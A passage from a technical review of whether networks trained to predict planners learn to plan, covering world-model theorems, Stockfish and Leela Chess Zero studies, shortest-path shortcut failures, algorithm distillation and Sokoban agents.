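| About n | Any task for a machine that reads symbols in order and remembers one of a fixed number of states |
| About n² | Whether a route exists on a map of one-way roads |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by some power of n |

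The proof works by simulation. If a simple computer (a Turing machine) runs a program for t steps, a transformer can reproduce the run in t written steps. So if the planner is such a program, a predictor could forecast it exactly by copying its calculation step by step. The predictor would then be planning in its written steps.

These positive results depend on slight changes to the standard transformer design. They also show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them, and networks trained on path-finding do sometimes fail.

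### What success at many goals requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that good behaviour can imply that an agent has learned a *world model*, meaning a set of approximate probabilities for what happens next, given the current state and the agent's action. The proof concerns an agent that receives a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other, and its rules must not change.

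Suppose each attempt to cross a mountain pass succeeds with probability 70%, and we want to recover that number from the agent's choices. We can give the agent the goal of either turning left and then getting through at most k times in ten attempts, or turning right and then getting through more than k times. When k is 6, turning right gives a 65% chance of success, so a good agent turns right. When k is 7, turning left gives a 62% chance, so it turns left, and we can infer the 70% from this switch at 7 out of 10.

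The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Let n be the largest number of subgoals it can handle in sequence, and let δ be its failure rate, meaning how far its chance of success may fall below the best possible, as a fraction of the best. If the true probability is p, Richens and colleagues proved that

error in the recovered probability ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

When p is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for goals with 11 subgoals and at most 0.07 for goals with 101. This bound does not apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal even though nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

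They also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, these agents failed completely on some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues proved their theorem for agents, so applying it to predictors requires a further, though short, inference. A predictor that receives a situation and a person's goal and returns the action the person will take has the same inputs and outputs as the agents in the theorem. The theorem concerns only that mapping, so it doesn't matter that the predictor never acts. If someone who followed its predictions would achieve the goals almost as often as the best possible agent, then the predictions encode a world model.

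Real predictors may not meet these conditions, since many have to infer the goal from a person's earlier moves. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that earlier theorems recover the world model by querying a mapping from a known task to a policy. If the agent sees only its own history, the information has to be in its memory, so the proof has to be about that memory.

The records must also cover the right goals, and few people ever try to cross a mountain pass at most six times in ten. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) concludes that an agent only has to learn the transitions that matter for what it can do. A good predictor of commuters might therefore encode how often the trains run late but nothing about mountain passes.

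High accuracy on individual choices is not enough either. If each forecast has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, someone who follows 100 in a row has only a 37% chance of making no mistakes. If any mistake means failing the goal, the failure rate is 63%. The original theorem tolerates any failure rate below 100%, but it assumes an agent that never chooses at random. People are less consistent, so a predictor of people usually returns probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that their failure rate is below 50%. Nayebi showed that a low average failure rate across the test goals is enough, even if the agent does badly on some.

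People also act on false beliefs. If everyone in the records believes that attempts to cross the pass succeed only half the time, accurate forecasts of their choices will encode 50% instead of the actual 70%. Richens and colleagues covered a similar case. If an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, their method recovers that model, whether or not that model is true.

Even an accurate world model of this kind describes only the effects of the agent's own actions, and Bellot and colleagues assumed their medical system already had that information. The two models in their example made the same predictions about both treatments and differed only about a change in blood pressure that neither treatment caused. Nayebi proved that such a world model is generally not enough to answer counterfactual questions either, such as whether a patient who recovered on one treatment would also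 have recovered on the other.

Having a world model also doesn't amount to planning. Suppose a table has eleven rows, one for each value of k from 0 to 10, and lists "right" up to 6 and "left" from 7 onwards. Anyone can work out the 70% from this table, so it encodes that part of a world model in the theorem's sense, but it never compares two courses of action. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

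### Planning less by predicting oneself

A system that compares its options can avoid most of the work if it can predict its own later choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of idealised agents that jointly predict their own actions and what they will observe. These agents turn their predictions into behaviour through either optimal planning or policy distillation, which trains a direct policy.

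Suppose an agent faces ten choices in a row, with three options each time, and each action has exactly one possible result. A full search would compare 3^10 = 59,049 sequences of actions. If the agent can predict the later choices it would make after each current option, it has only three futures to compare.

The traveller could use this method at the first fork. If he expects to take the 3 at the second fork, the left-hand road is worth 3, and he can choose it without searching the second fork. If he has a bad habit of taking the branch worth 0, he will correctly value the left-hand road at 0 and turn right. But if he reaches the second fork, he can compare the two prizes there and take the 3. Once he expects to do this in future, he will value the left-hand road at 3 when he is at the first fork, so a series of small comparisons made at different times can replace one long search.

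A predictor of planners already has much of what this method needs, because it forecasts the planner's later choices. It could use those forecasts to work out where each option leads, compare the results and predict the option that is best for the planner. This would still count as search, though very shallow search. If training stored the results in an amortised policy, the model would no longer need to make even that comparison.

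Meulemans and colleagues specify the agent's goal as a reward, separately from its predictive model. The agent chooses actions based on the reward it expects. Without this reward, the model would still forecast the agent's actions, but it would provide no basis for preferring one to another.

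## Networks trained to copy planners whose method is known

Researchers can study what a predictor of planners learns by training a network on the choices of a program whose method they know. They can generate as many examples as they need, work out the program's choice in any new situation, and check whether the network still predicts it correctly.

### A chess engine's judgements

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, searches possible continuations of a game and evaluates the resulting positions. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations in a single forward pass. They took positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to rate each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the player's chance of winning. Their largest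 network has 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It takes a position and a move and predicts which of 128 ranges Stockfish's estimate falls into. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

In fast games against people on Lichess, this program earned a grandmaster-level Elo rating of 2895. Elo ratings measure playing strength from game results. The program did worse against other programs. The table gives ratings from a tournament between programs and the share of 10,000 chess puzzles that each solved completely. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

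| Player | Tree search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | no | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's value network alone | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with 400 search simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Memorisation can't explain the puzzle results, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. But the largest transformer is still rated 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish it learned from, which under the standard Elo formula means scoring about one point in every twelve games against it. Part of the gap is probably due to the network's design. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a transformer that Leela's developers built specially for chess, and Ruoss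 and colleagues acknowledge that this transformer outplays their networks of similar size while using less computation.

Ruoss and colleagues' chess program compares every legal move before choosing, which amounts to a one-step search, although they describe it as playing without explicit search. They also trained a small network to name Stockfish's best move directly. It solved 65.7% of a smaller set of puzzles, against 83.3% for a network of the same size that rated each move. In games between the two, the direct version was 492 Elo points weaker. Some of this gap came from having less data, since a position has only one best move but about 30 legal moves to rate. With equal numbers of training examples, the gap fell to 252 points. Ruoss and colleagues suspected that a best move alone carries too little information. Records of human decisions have the same weakness, because they usually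 include the option a person chose but not how that person rated the others.

The program also had trouble finishing games it was winning. It rates each position with no memory of earlier ones, so it could switch between several ways of winning without completing any. When its top five moves all had predicted chances of winning above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose among them. The Lichess ratings therefore partly reflect Stockfish's search.

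Small networks trained to copy Stockfish's judgements did no better when Stockfish had more time to search. They solved 83.3% of the chess puzzles when each judgement took half a second, and 84.0% when each took 0.05 seconds. The networks may have learned mainly the patterns that a brief search can reveal.

The 9-million-parameter network played much worse when the starting position changed. Its rating was 2054 in ordinary games against other programs, but only 1539 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces move as usual but those on the back row start in a random order. A chess engine that searches can run the same search from any starting position, whereas much of what this network learned seems to depend on familiar arrangements. A larger network's rating might have fallen less.

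### A shortcut that hides the only decision

Routes on a map are much simpler than chess, but a network can fail completely to predict them. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses maps in which several roads leave a central town and never meet again. A traveller starts there and wants to reach the town at the end of one of the roads. The network receives the map and the destination, then predicts his route one town at a time.

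Each network trained on 200,000 maps of the same shape, with the towns numbered differently each time. The networks included a small transformer, a larger one already trained on ordinary text, and Mamba, which has a different design. All of them fit the training maps perfectly. On new maps with d roads, they found the right route about 1/d of the time, no better than picking a road at random.

The failure comes from the usual way of training a network to predict the next item in a sequence. At each step, the network is given the correct route so far, even if it would have predicted a different one. Once the route is on a road, each town leads to only one further town, so the network can look up the next town whatever the destination. Only the first step requires working out where the roads lead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to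 do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. When they started a network on a randomly chosen road, it almost always followed that road to the end, even if it led to the wrong town.

Average accuracy can hide this failure. Suppose there are five roads and each route has five steps. A network that guesses the first step and looks up the others gets 20% of first steps right and 100% of the rest, so it predicts 84% of all steps correctly even though it predicts the traveller's choice of road no better than chance.

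Errors on the first step may not be enough to make the network learn the full solution. The easiest solution is to start at the destination and trace the road back to the centre, but this requires a chain of lookups, and one wrong link makes the answer wrong. Training therefore gets almost no signal from a chain that is nearly right. If each of five links could be any of ten operations, only one of the 100,000 possible chains works. Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated this kind of obstacle to learning a search.

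The networks could represent the solution. Even small networks learned the task when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained them to write the route backwards from the destination, which made every step a simple lookup. The researchers also hid the earlier steps during training, so that a network had to produce the whole route from the map alone. This was usually too hard, but on some of the easier maps the networks learned to choose the right road.

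Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar happens with fiction. A novel may describe a conflict, then the backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. A model can learn to predict the resolution from the preceding backstory without learning that the author had to plan the backstory before writing the conflict. Training rewards a model for inferring an author's plan, as Yudkowsky said, but the model may not learn to do this.

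### A search that training did find

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained networks to find only the first step of a route, and the networks did learn to find it. Each network received a list of one-way roads, a starting place and a destination, and had to name a next stop from which the traveller could reach the destination. The main network had only six layers and trained on 883 million maps with up to 41 places, more than 4,000 times as many maps as in the star experiment.

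The network's accuracy depended heavily on the maps used in training. Ordinary random maps rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them had low accuracy when it had to look five steps ahead. Saparov and colleagues then built maps on which simple shortcuts fail and the required look-ahead varies evenly from 1 to 20 steps. A network trained on these was almost perfect on every kind of map they tested. The short cases may have let it learn the long ones gradually, which the star maps did not allow, but this experiment and the star-map one differ in too many ways to be sure.

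To find out how the network did this, the researchers altered the connections that pass information between parts of the input and measured the effect on its answer. They found that the activations for each place store a set of places reachable from it, and that each layer merges these sets. If, after one layer, the set for place 1 includes place 3 and the set for place 3 includes place 5, the next layer can add place 5 to the set for place 1. The distance covered can therefore double with every layer. This method accounted for almost all the examples they analysed in the trained networks, and they did not find it in an untrained one.

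A network that works out where each next stop leads, then picks one that leads to the destination, is doing a form of search. But the analysis mainly traced how information travels along the correct route, so it is stronger evidence of look-ahead than of how the network rejects the other stops. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may also use other rules.

A network trained on maps that needed at most 12 steps of look-ahead could also handle maps that needed 13 or 14, but no more. As the maps grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and larger networks did not learn more reliably. All these networks were tiny compared with modern language models, and Saparov and colleagues concede that much larger ones might behave differently.

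### Copying the working as well as the answer

In all these experiments, the network saw what the planner chose but not how it chose. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) compared this kind of training with training that also showed how the planner chose. The planner was A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route. A* keeps a list of places it could explore next. It scores each place by adding its distance from the start and its estimated distance from the goal, then explores the one with the lowest total. A place 4 steps from the start and about 3 from the goal has a total of 7, so A* explores it before a place with a total of 9.

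They trained some transformers to write only the finished route, and others to write a log of every place A* considered and explored, followed by the route. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, the networks that wrote the log did much better, even when they were smaller. On more than 90% of test mazes, they reproduced a log of thousands of symbols without a single error. As the mazes grew, the accuracy of the answer-only networks fell quickly, while the others held up well. (In this last comparison a network had 64 attempts at each maze and needed only one optimal route.)

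The advantage was smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto targets and can get stuck after one wrong move. With 45 million parameters, the answer-only version found the best solution to 86.8% of 200 new puzzles, compared with 90.8% for the version that wrote the log. With 175 million parameters, the figures were 90.0% and 93.2%, but the two versions solved about the same number of puzzles when longer solutions also counted.

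When a network writes out an A* search, the search is in its output, so we can see whether it plans without looking inside it. Writing out the search this way is a practical case of the step-by-step simulation that Merrill and Sabharwal proved possible. But writing out the steps doesn't always make a search easy to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained networks to predict each step of a depth-first search, which follows one road as far as it can and then backtracks. Three layers were enough, but the networks still struggled more as the maps grew.

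Lehnert and colleagues also produced a network, Searchformer, that searches more efficiently than the A* program it first copied. They sampled 32 logs for each training puzzle, kept the shortest that ended in an optimal solution, and trained the network further on those. After three rounds, its logs were 26.8% shorter than those of A* on average, and it found an optimal solution to 93.7% of the test puzzles. The improvement came from training on selected successful searches rather than from learning to predict what a planner will do.

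People seldom record their thinking in such detail. A chess database contains the moves the players made, but not the lines they considered and rejected.

### Copying agents that are still learning

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to predict agents that were getting better at a task. In one experiment, an agent explores a dark room of 9 by 9 squares. It knows its own position and gets a reward when it reaches a hidden square. They used a standard reinforcement-learning program, which improves an agent's behaviour through trial and error, and recorded its progress on many such tasks. The transformer learned to predict each action aₜ from the current observation oₜ and the history hₜ₋₁ of earlier observations, actions and rewards, by minimising

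loss = −Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

They then froze the transformer's parameters, put it in new rooms and carried out the actions it predicted. It still got better with practice.

As a simpler case, suppose the recorded travellers choose between two roads at random until they find a prize, then keep taking the road that led to it. The prize is on the left for half of them and on the right for the other half. A predictor given only the current trip can do no better than 50–50, but one also given earlier trips can learn that travellers return to the road where they found the prize. If someone acts on the second predictor's predictions and feeds the results back to it, it will also try the roads until one leads to the prize, then keep choosing that road.

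The experiments fit this explanation. The transformer began to improve with practice only when its context held about one whole attempt at the task, and it needed two to four attempts in context to become nearly optimal. A transformer trained only on records of finished experts mostly failed to explore, because those experts had already learned where the reward was and their records contained no search for it.

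Laskin and colleagues also tested the method on a row of ten slot machines. Rewards were more likely on odd-numbered machines in 95% of the training cases, and on even-numbered machines in 95% of the test cases. The transformer still did nearly as well as the learning program it had copied, so it hadn't just memorised which machines tend to give rewards. This is good evidence that it learned a general way of using rewards, but not that it plans, since an agent can improve by repeating choices that were rewarded before, without thinking ahead.

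Whether the predictor reproduces the learning rule depends on the history it is given. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) defines a learning algorithm as a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action. The loss above is lowest when the predictor's probabilities match the average behaviour of the recorded agents, given that history. If the history contains everything the agents' choices depended on, this average is the learning rule. If it leaves out earlier attempts, the predictor averages over agents with different experiences, as in the 50–50 forecast. Low loss also does not guarantee accurate predictions for histories unlike those in the records.

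*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, treats the choice of histories as the critical part of the design and warns that noisy agents can make it unclear what the predictor should learn. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that collecting the histories can take thousands of training runs, and that the ability to learn from context can fade as training continues.

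### Agents that want different things

A predictor may also have to work out what an agent wants. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network called ToMnet to predict artificial agents in 11-by-11 grids with random walls and four objects. Each agent valued the objects differently and planned with value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every square from the values of its neighbours until the values stop changing. For example, if an object is worth 1 and each step subtracts 0.1, the square next to the object has a value of 0.9 and the next one out has a value of 0.8. The agent then moves towards higher values.

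ToMnet did not receive these values. It was given an agent's behaviour in up to five earlier grids, which it summarised and used to predict what the agent would do in a new one. Its predictions broadly matched the agents' behaviour and improved when it was given more of their past behaviour. With no past behaviour as input, it still made sensible predictions, such as that an agent would go to the only object it could reach.

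All the agents in this experiment planned optimally, which avoids the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. If every agent in the training data heads efficiently for what it values, a predictor can infer an agent's preferences from where it goes. Those preferences would be harder to infer if the agent sometimes planned badly.

It is less clear that ToMnet had to plan to predict these agents. Its designers did not expect it to copy the agents' method. *Theory of Machine Networks* (2018) quotes the designers' view that a model of other minds "should make little to no reference to the agents' true underlying structure". *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a later model, CogToM, which relies on stored examples of past behaviour. It also predicted agents' goals and paths accurately in a grid world after a few observations, so this kind of task may not require planning.

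### Detours in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained three transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns, to produce a route from a given start to a given destination. One was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some noise added, and the third on random walks through the streets. The first predicts a planner's routes, since finding a shortest route means comparing possible ones.

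To test whether the transformers had learned a coherent map, Vafa and colleagues introduced detours. At each turn, there was a fixed chance that they would replace the transformer's choice with a random legal turn. The table gives the share of rides that succeeded.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
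| Noisy shortest routes | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

If the rides were around 40 turns long, a 1% chance of a detour per turn would produce at least one detour in about a third of them. The fall from 99% to 69% would then mean that almost every ride with a detour failed.

The transformer trained on random walks coped much better, even though those walks were not efficient routes to anywhere. A likely reason is that random walks cover more of the city, while shortest routes show little about how to recover from a wrong turn. A network can therefore learn less about the world by predicting a good planner than by predicting someone who wanders.

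Researchers can also test the map without detours by comparing two rides that end at different street corners, where different turns are legal. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, counts how often a network tells two such rides apart, meaning it gives a continuation more than 1% probability after the ride where it is legal and less than 1% after the other. A network that usually predicts the next turn correctly can still confuse places on similar-looking routes.

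Failing a detour test doesn't prove that the network has no map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined 10,000 rides with detours at 75% of turns, each forcing the network to take the least likely turn that still left the destination within reach. The network reached the destination on 63.6% of rides, made an illegal turn on 25.6% and stopped in the wrong place on the rest. Single detours did not immediately disrupt its internal record of its position, but repeated ones took it far from its destination and deep into unusual routes, where that record weakened. Editing the network's activations to correct its position allowed it to recover, which suggests that at least some failures came from losing track of where it was rather than from a bad map.

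### When copying produces a general method

Some extra training data can make shortcuts worse, even if it adds variety. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied networks that have to tell whether two places on a map are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can implement an exact method if no two connected places are more than 3^L steps apart. With three layers, the limit is 27 steps.

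They also proved that whether the network learns this method depends on its training maps. Training on maps within the limit pushes it towards the exact method. The network cannot solve maps beyond the limit exactly, but it can reduce its errors on them with a rule of thumb based on how many roads meet at each place, and training on such maps pushes it towards that rule. In experiments, keeping the training maps within the limit led ordinary transformers to learn the exact method too.

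This fits the results of Saparov and colleagues. Their network needed to train on maps where shortcuts fail, and it had more layers than the longest of those maps required. Training data for a general method should therefore include many problems that a shortcut gets wrong and few that the network is too shallow to solve.

Chess probably meets the first condition better than the second. A database of 10 million games contains many positions where simple rules fail, but some of them may require Stockfish to do a longer chain of calculation than a 16-layer network can carry out. If the theorem's conclusion also holds for chess, which nobody has proved, training on the positions that need longer calculation would favour rules of thumb. A network could then learn to plan more easily by copying a weaker player that looks only two or three moves ahead than by copying Stockfish.

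## Inside networks that look ahead: chess and Sokoban

Leela Chess Zero's developers built its neural network to win chess games. The network learns by predicting a planner's decisions, and three groups of researchers have looked inside it to find out whether it plans.

### How Leela's network learns to forecast a search

Leela chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, with help from the network. The network's *policy* output gives each legal move a probability, and its *value* output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek describe the search in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. It repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated yet. At each step it takes the move with the highest score:

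score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

N is the number of times the search has tried this move. Q is the average value of the positions it reached after this move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the policy output's probability for the move, and c controls how much P counts. The total is the number of times the search has tried any move from this position.

Suppose c is 2 and the search has made 64 visits. A capture has a P of 0.6, 55 visits and an average value of 0.10. A sacrifice has a P of 0.1, 9 visits and an average value of 0.30. The capture scores 0.10 + 0.17 = 0.27 and the sacrifice scores 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46. The search therefore tries the sacrifice next, even though the network gave the capture a higher P.

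When a search ends in a training game, each move's share of the visits becomes the training target for the policy output. If the search visited three moves 600, 150 and 50 times, the targets are 75%, 18.75% and 6.25%. Training then minimises

loss = −Σ (share of visits) × log(predicted probability)

The network therefore learns to predict how a search will divide its computation among possible moves. This target contains more information than the best move alone, which Ruoss and colleagues suspected was too little to learn from.

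All three groups studied the same version, a 15-layer transformer called T82. Jenner and colleagues confirm that it learned from searches an earlier model had run, so it predicts another system's choices. The researchers removed the search and gave the network one forward pass per position. Even without search, a program using a slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess.

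Two features of this training make it harder to say where any planning comes from. The searches used a network much like the one learning from them, so the new network is partly learning to predict the earlier network's tendencies. The value output also shares layers with the policy output and learns to predict who won each game, and representing future moves could help with that task too.

### Choosing positions and altering them

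Jenner and colleagues looked for chess positions where calculation should matter, since even strong human players don't calculate in every position. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line at least three moves long. (A move here means one player's turn, so the second move is the opponent's reply.) They kept puzzles in which Leela's network gave each of the solver's moves at least 50% probability, while a Leela network with only 390,000 parameters gave none of them more than 10%. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to foresee. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

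In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, where a pawn has to capture it. White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The knight move looks like a mistake unless one foresees the rook move.

For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred altered boards by adding or removing a pawn or by moving another piece. They kept one that made Leela's network much less likely to choose the winning move but hardly changed the tiny network's output. They then patched activations from that board into Leela's run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. They could patch single squares because Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

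They measured the damage in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move. Unsurprisingly, the square that differed between the boards mattered most in the early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in the last layers. But in the middle layers, the square where the *third* move lands, h4 in the example, mattered most. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. By comparison, patching the most damaging of the 61 other squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

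### Carrying information back from a later move

The network chooses its first move using the activations on that move's start and end squares, so information about h4 has to reach g6. In a transformer, attention heads carry information between squares. For each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much one square receives from the other.

When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one by one, head 12 in layer 12 had a much larger effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest attention weight carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting only this weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights in a forward pass. Removing the other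 4,095 weights in the same head had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to work out what a later move would achieve. The researchers found 22 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 for a bishop and 29 for a rook. When the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, but let them connect that square with the rook's starting square. The network could still represent the rook's move, but not what the rook would attack from its new square. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose best line went beyond three moves. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

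The last test was the probe described earlier, which predicted the move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The probe is given the square of the first move and compares the network's activations at that square with those at every other square to find where the third move will land. It was most accurate after layer 12. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that have a single best line and that the network solves. Accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary positions, where several continuations are often reasonable.

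These results are good evidence of look-ahead, because the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. However, the selection of puzzles raised the share in which the first two moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in the selected puzzles without this pattern. For head 12 in layer 12, the main result reversed, and removing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing the single one. Jenner and colleagues suggest that parts of the network may specialise in sacrifices. They also say that the transformer trained on Stockfish's judgements might look ahead, since it is similar in design and strength.

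### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, which are the solver's third and fourth turns. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. For the seventh move, their accuracy was low, though still better than on an untrained network. "Up to seven moves ahead" therefore refers to the furthest move of which Cruz found any trace, and the network does not reliably calculate that far.

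Cruz sorted the puzzles by where the moves land. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third lands on another, as in the knight sacrifice on g6. In a "123" puzzle, all three squares are different. Head 12 in layer 12 mattered most in the "112" group, while no single head mattered much in the "123" group. Head 12 was also especially important when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active when it did not.

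The network also seems to process later moves much as it processes earlier ones. If an arrangement of squares produced a strong effect across moves one to three, the same arrangement tended to produce one across moves three to five. We would expect this if the network had a method it could apply repeatedly. But a pattern detector could also apply at several points in a sequence of moves, and Cruz concedes that the results cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

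To look for signs that the network considers alternatives, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, A and B, whose first moves the network gave about equal probability. Patching the square of B's first move made the network more likely to choose A. Patching the square of B's *third* move often did so too, and the same held with A and B reversed. The probability the network gave each first move therefore depended partly on what could follow it.

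The single line of play that Jenner and colleagues found is evidence of look-ahead but not of search. Cruz's results come closer to showing search, because the later moves of two lines both affect the choice of move.

A's gain when B loses is less informative, because the network's probabilities must add up to 100%. Anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability, even if the network doesn't compare the two moves until the end. A final comparison could be enough for a shallow search if each score reflects an evaluation of where the move leads. Cruz's patching shows that later squares affect the scores, but not that the network evaluates the resulting positions. The puzzles were also unusual, because each had to have two moves that the network rated almost equally.

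### When the network finds the answer and then drops it

Sandmann and colleagues found that a network that looks ahead correctly often doesn't play the move it finds. Their method, the *logit lens*, shows which move the network would choose if its calculation ended early. To see the choice at layer 5, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, keep the rescaling that those layers would have applied, and pass the result to the policy output.

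The solution to one puzzle is to sacrifice a knight on g3 with check. A pawn has to capture it, and another piece then gives checkmate on h6. The table shows which moves the network rated highest as the calculation progressed.

| Point in the network | Preferred kind of move |
|---|---|
| Before the first layer | A queen move |
| Early layers | Captures that win material |
| By layer 9 | Checks that force a reply |
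| Layer 12 | A quiet rook move |
| Final output | The knight sacrifice on g3 |

In this example, none of the moves ranked first at earlier layers is the network's final choice. The method shows only the top-ranked move at each layer, so the sequence could come from a search over candidate moves or from a network that gradually improves a single guess.

Playing strength rose through the network, mostly in the last few layers. Sandmann and colleagues used each layer's preferences to play in a tournament and measured Elo ratings of 993 at layer 5, 1082 at layer 10, 1670 at the second-to-last layer and 2268 at the final output.

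But those layers also discarded some correct answers. Using selection rules like Jenner and colleagues', the researchers found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer preferred the winning move and the final output did not. They also found 23,601 comparable puzzles that the network solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and 45.6% ended in checkmate. In 68.3%, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move that neither captured anything nor gave check.

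They then repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move was still unusually important, and probes identified that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Removing the single weight that carries information back from the third move still reduced the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. Somewhat smaller effects are unsurprising, because the correct move had little probability by the end.

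The researchers attribute this to a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in positions that call for a sacrifice. To test this, they found the change in activations that would make the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations in the opposite direction at the second-to-last layer. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

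This is causal evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes, but the intervention seems to do more than restore a discarded answer. With it, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had not previously solved at any layer. Puzzles reward sacrifices more often than ordinary games do, so making the network less cautious would probably help even where it had not found the solution.

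Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the correct move the most visits in 99.4% of them. Leela's training target therefore did not cause the errors, because a network that accurately predicted the search would have chosen the winning move in nearly all of these puzzles. Leela's output does not match the search in these positions, although the look-ahead inside the network still works.

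### Planning with nobody to predict

Leela's network shows that a model that predicts planners can look ahead, but not that predicting them made it do so. Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, is a useful comparison because it rewards looking ahead but has no opponent to predict.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on Sokoban by trial and error. A network received a reward of 10 for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. It was not given examples of good play, a model of how boxes move or a search program.

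Their most successful design was a small recurrent network with three layers. It runs through these layers three times before each action, and each run is called a *tick*. The network carries its activations from one tick to the next, even across actions, so it can continue a calculation for many ticks, whereas Leela's network has to finish in one forward pass.

The recurrent network did better than networks whose designers had built in a structure for planning:

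| Network | Built-in planning structure | Levels solved after 20 million steps | Levels solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | none | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep image network) | none | 14% | 96% |
| I2A | simulates future moves | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC | search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | value iteration | 12% | 56% |

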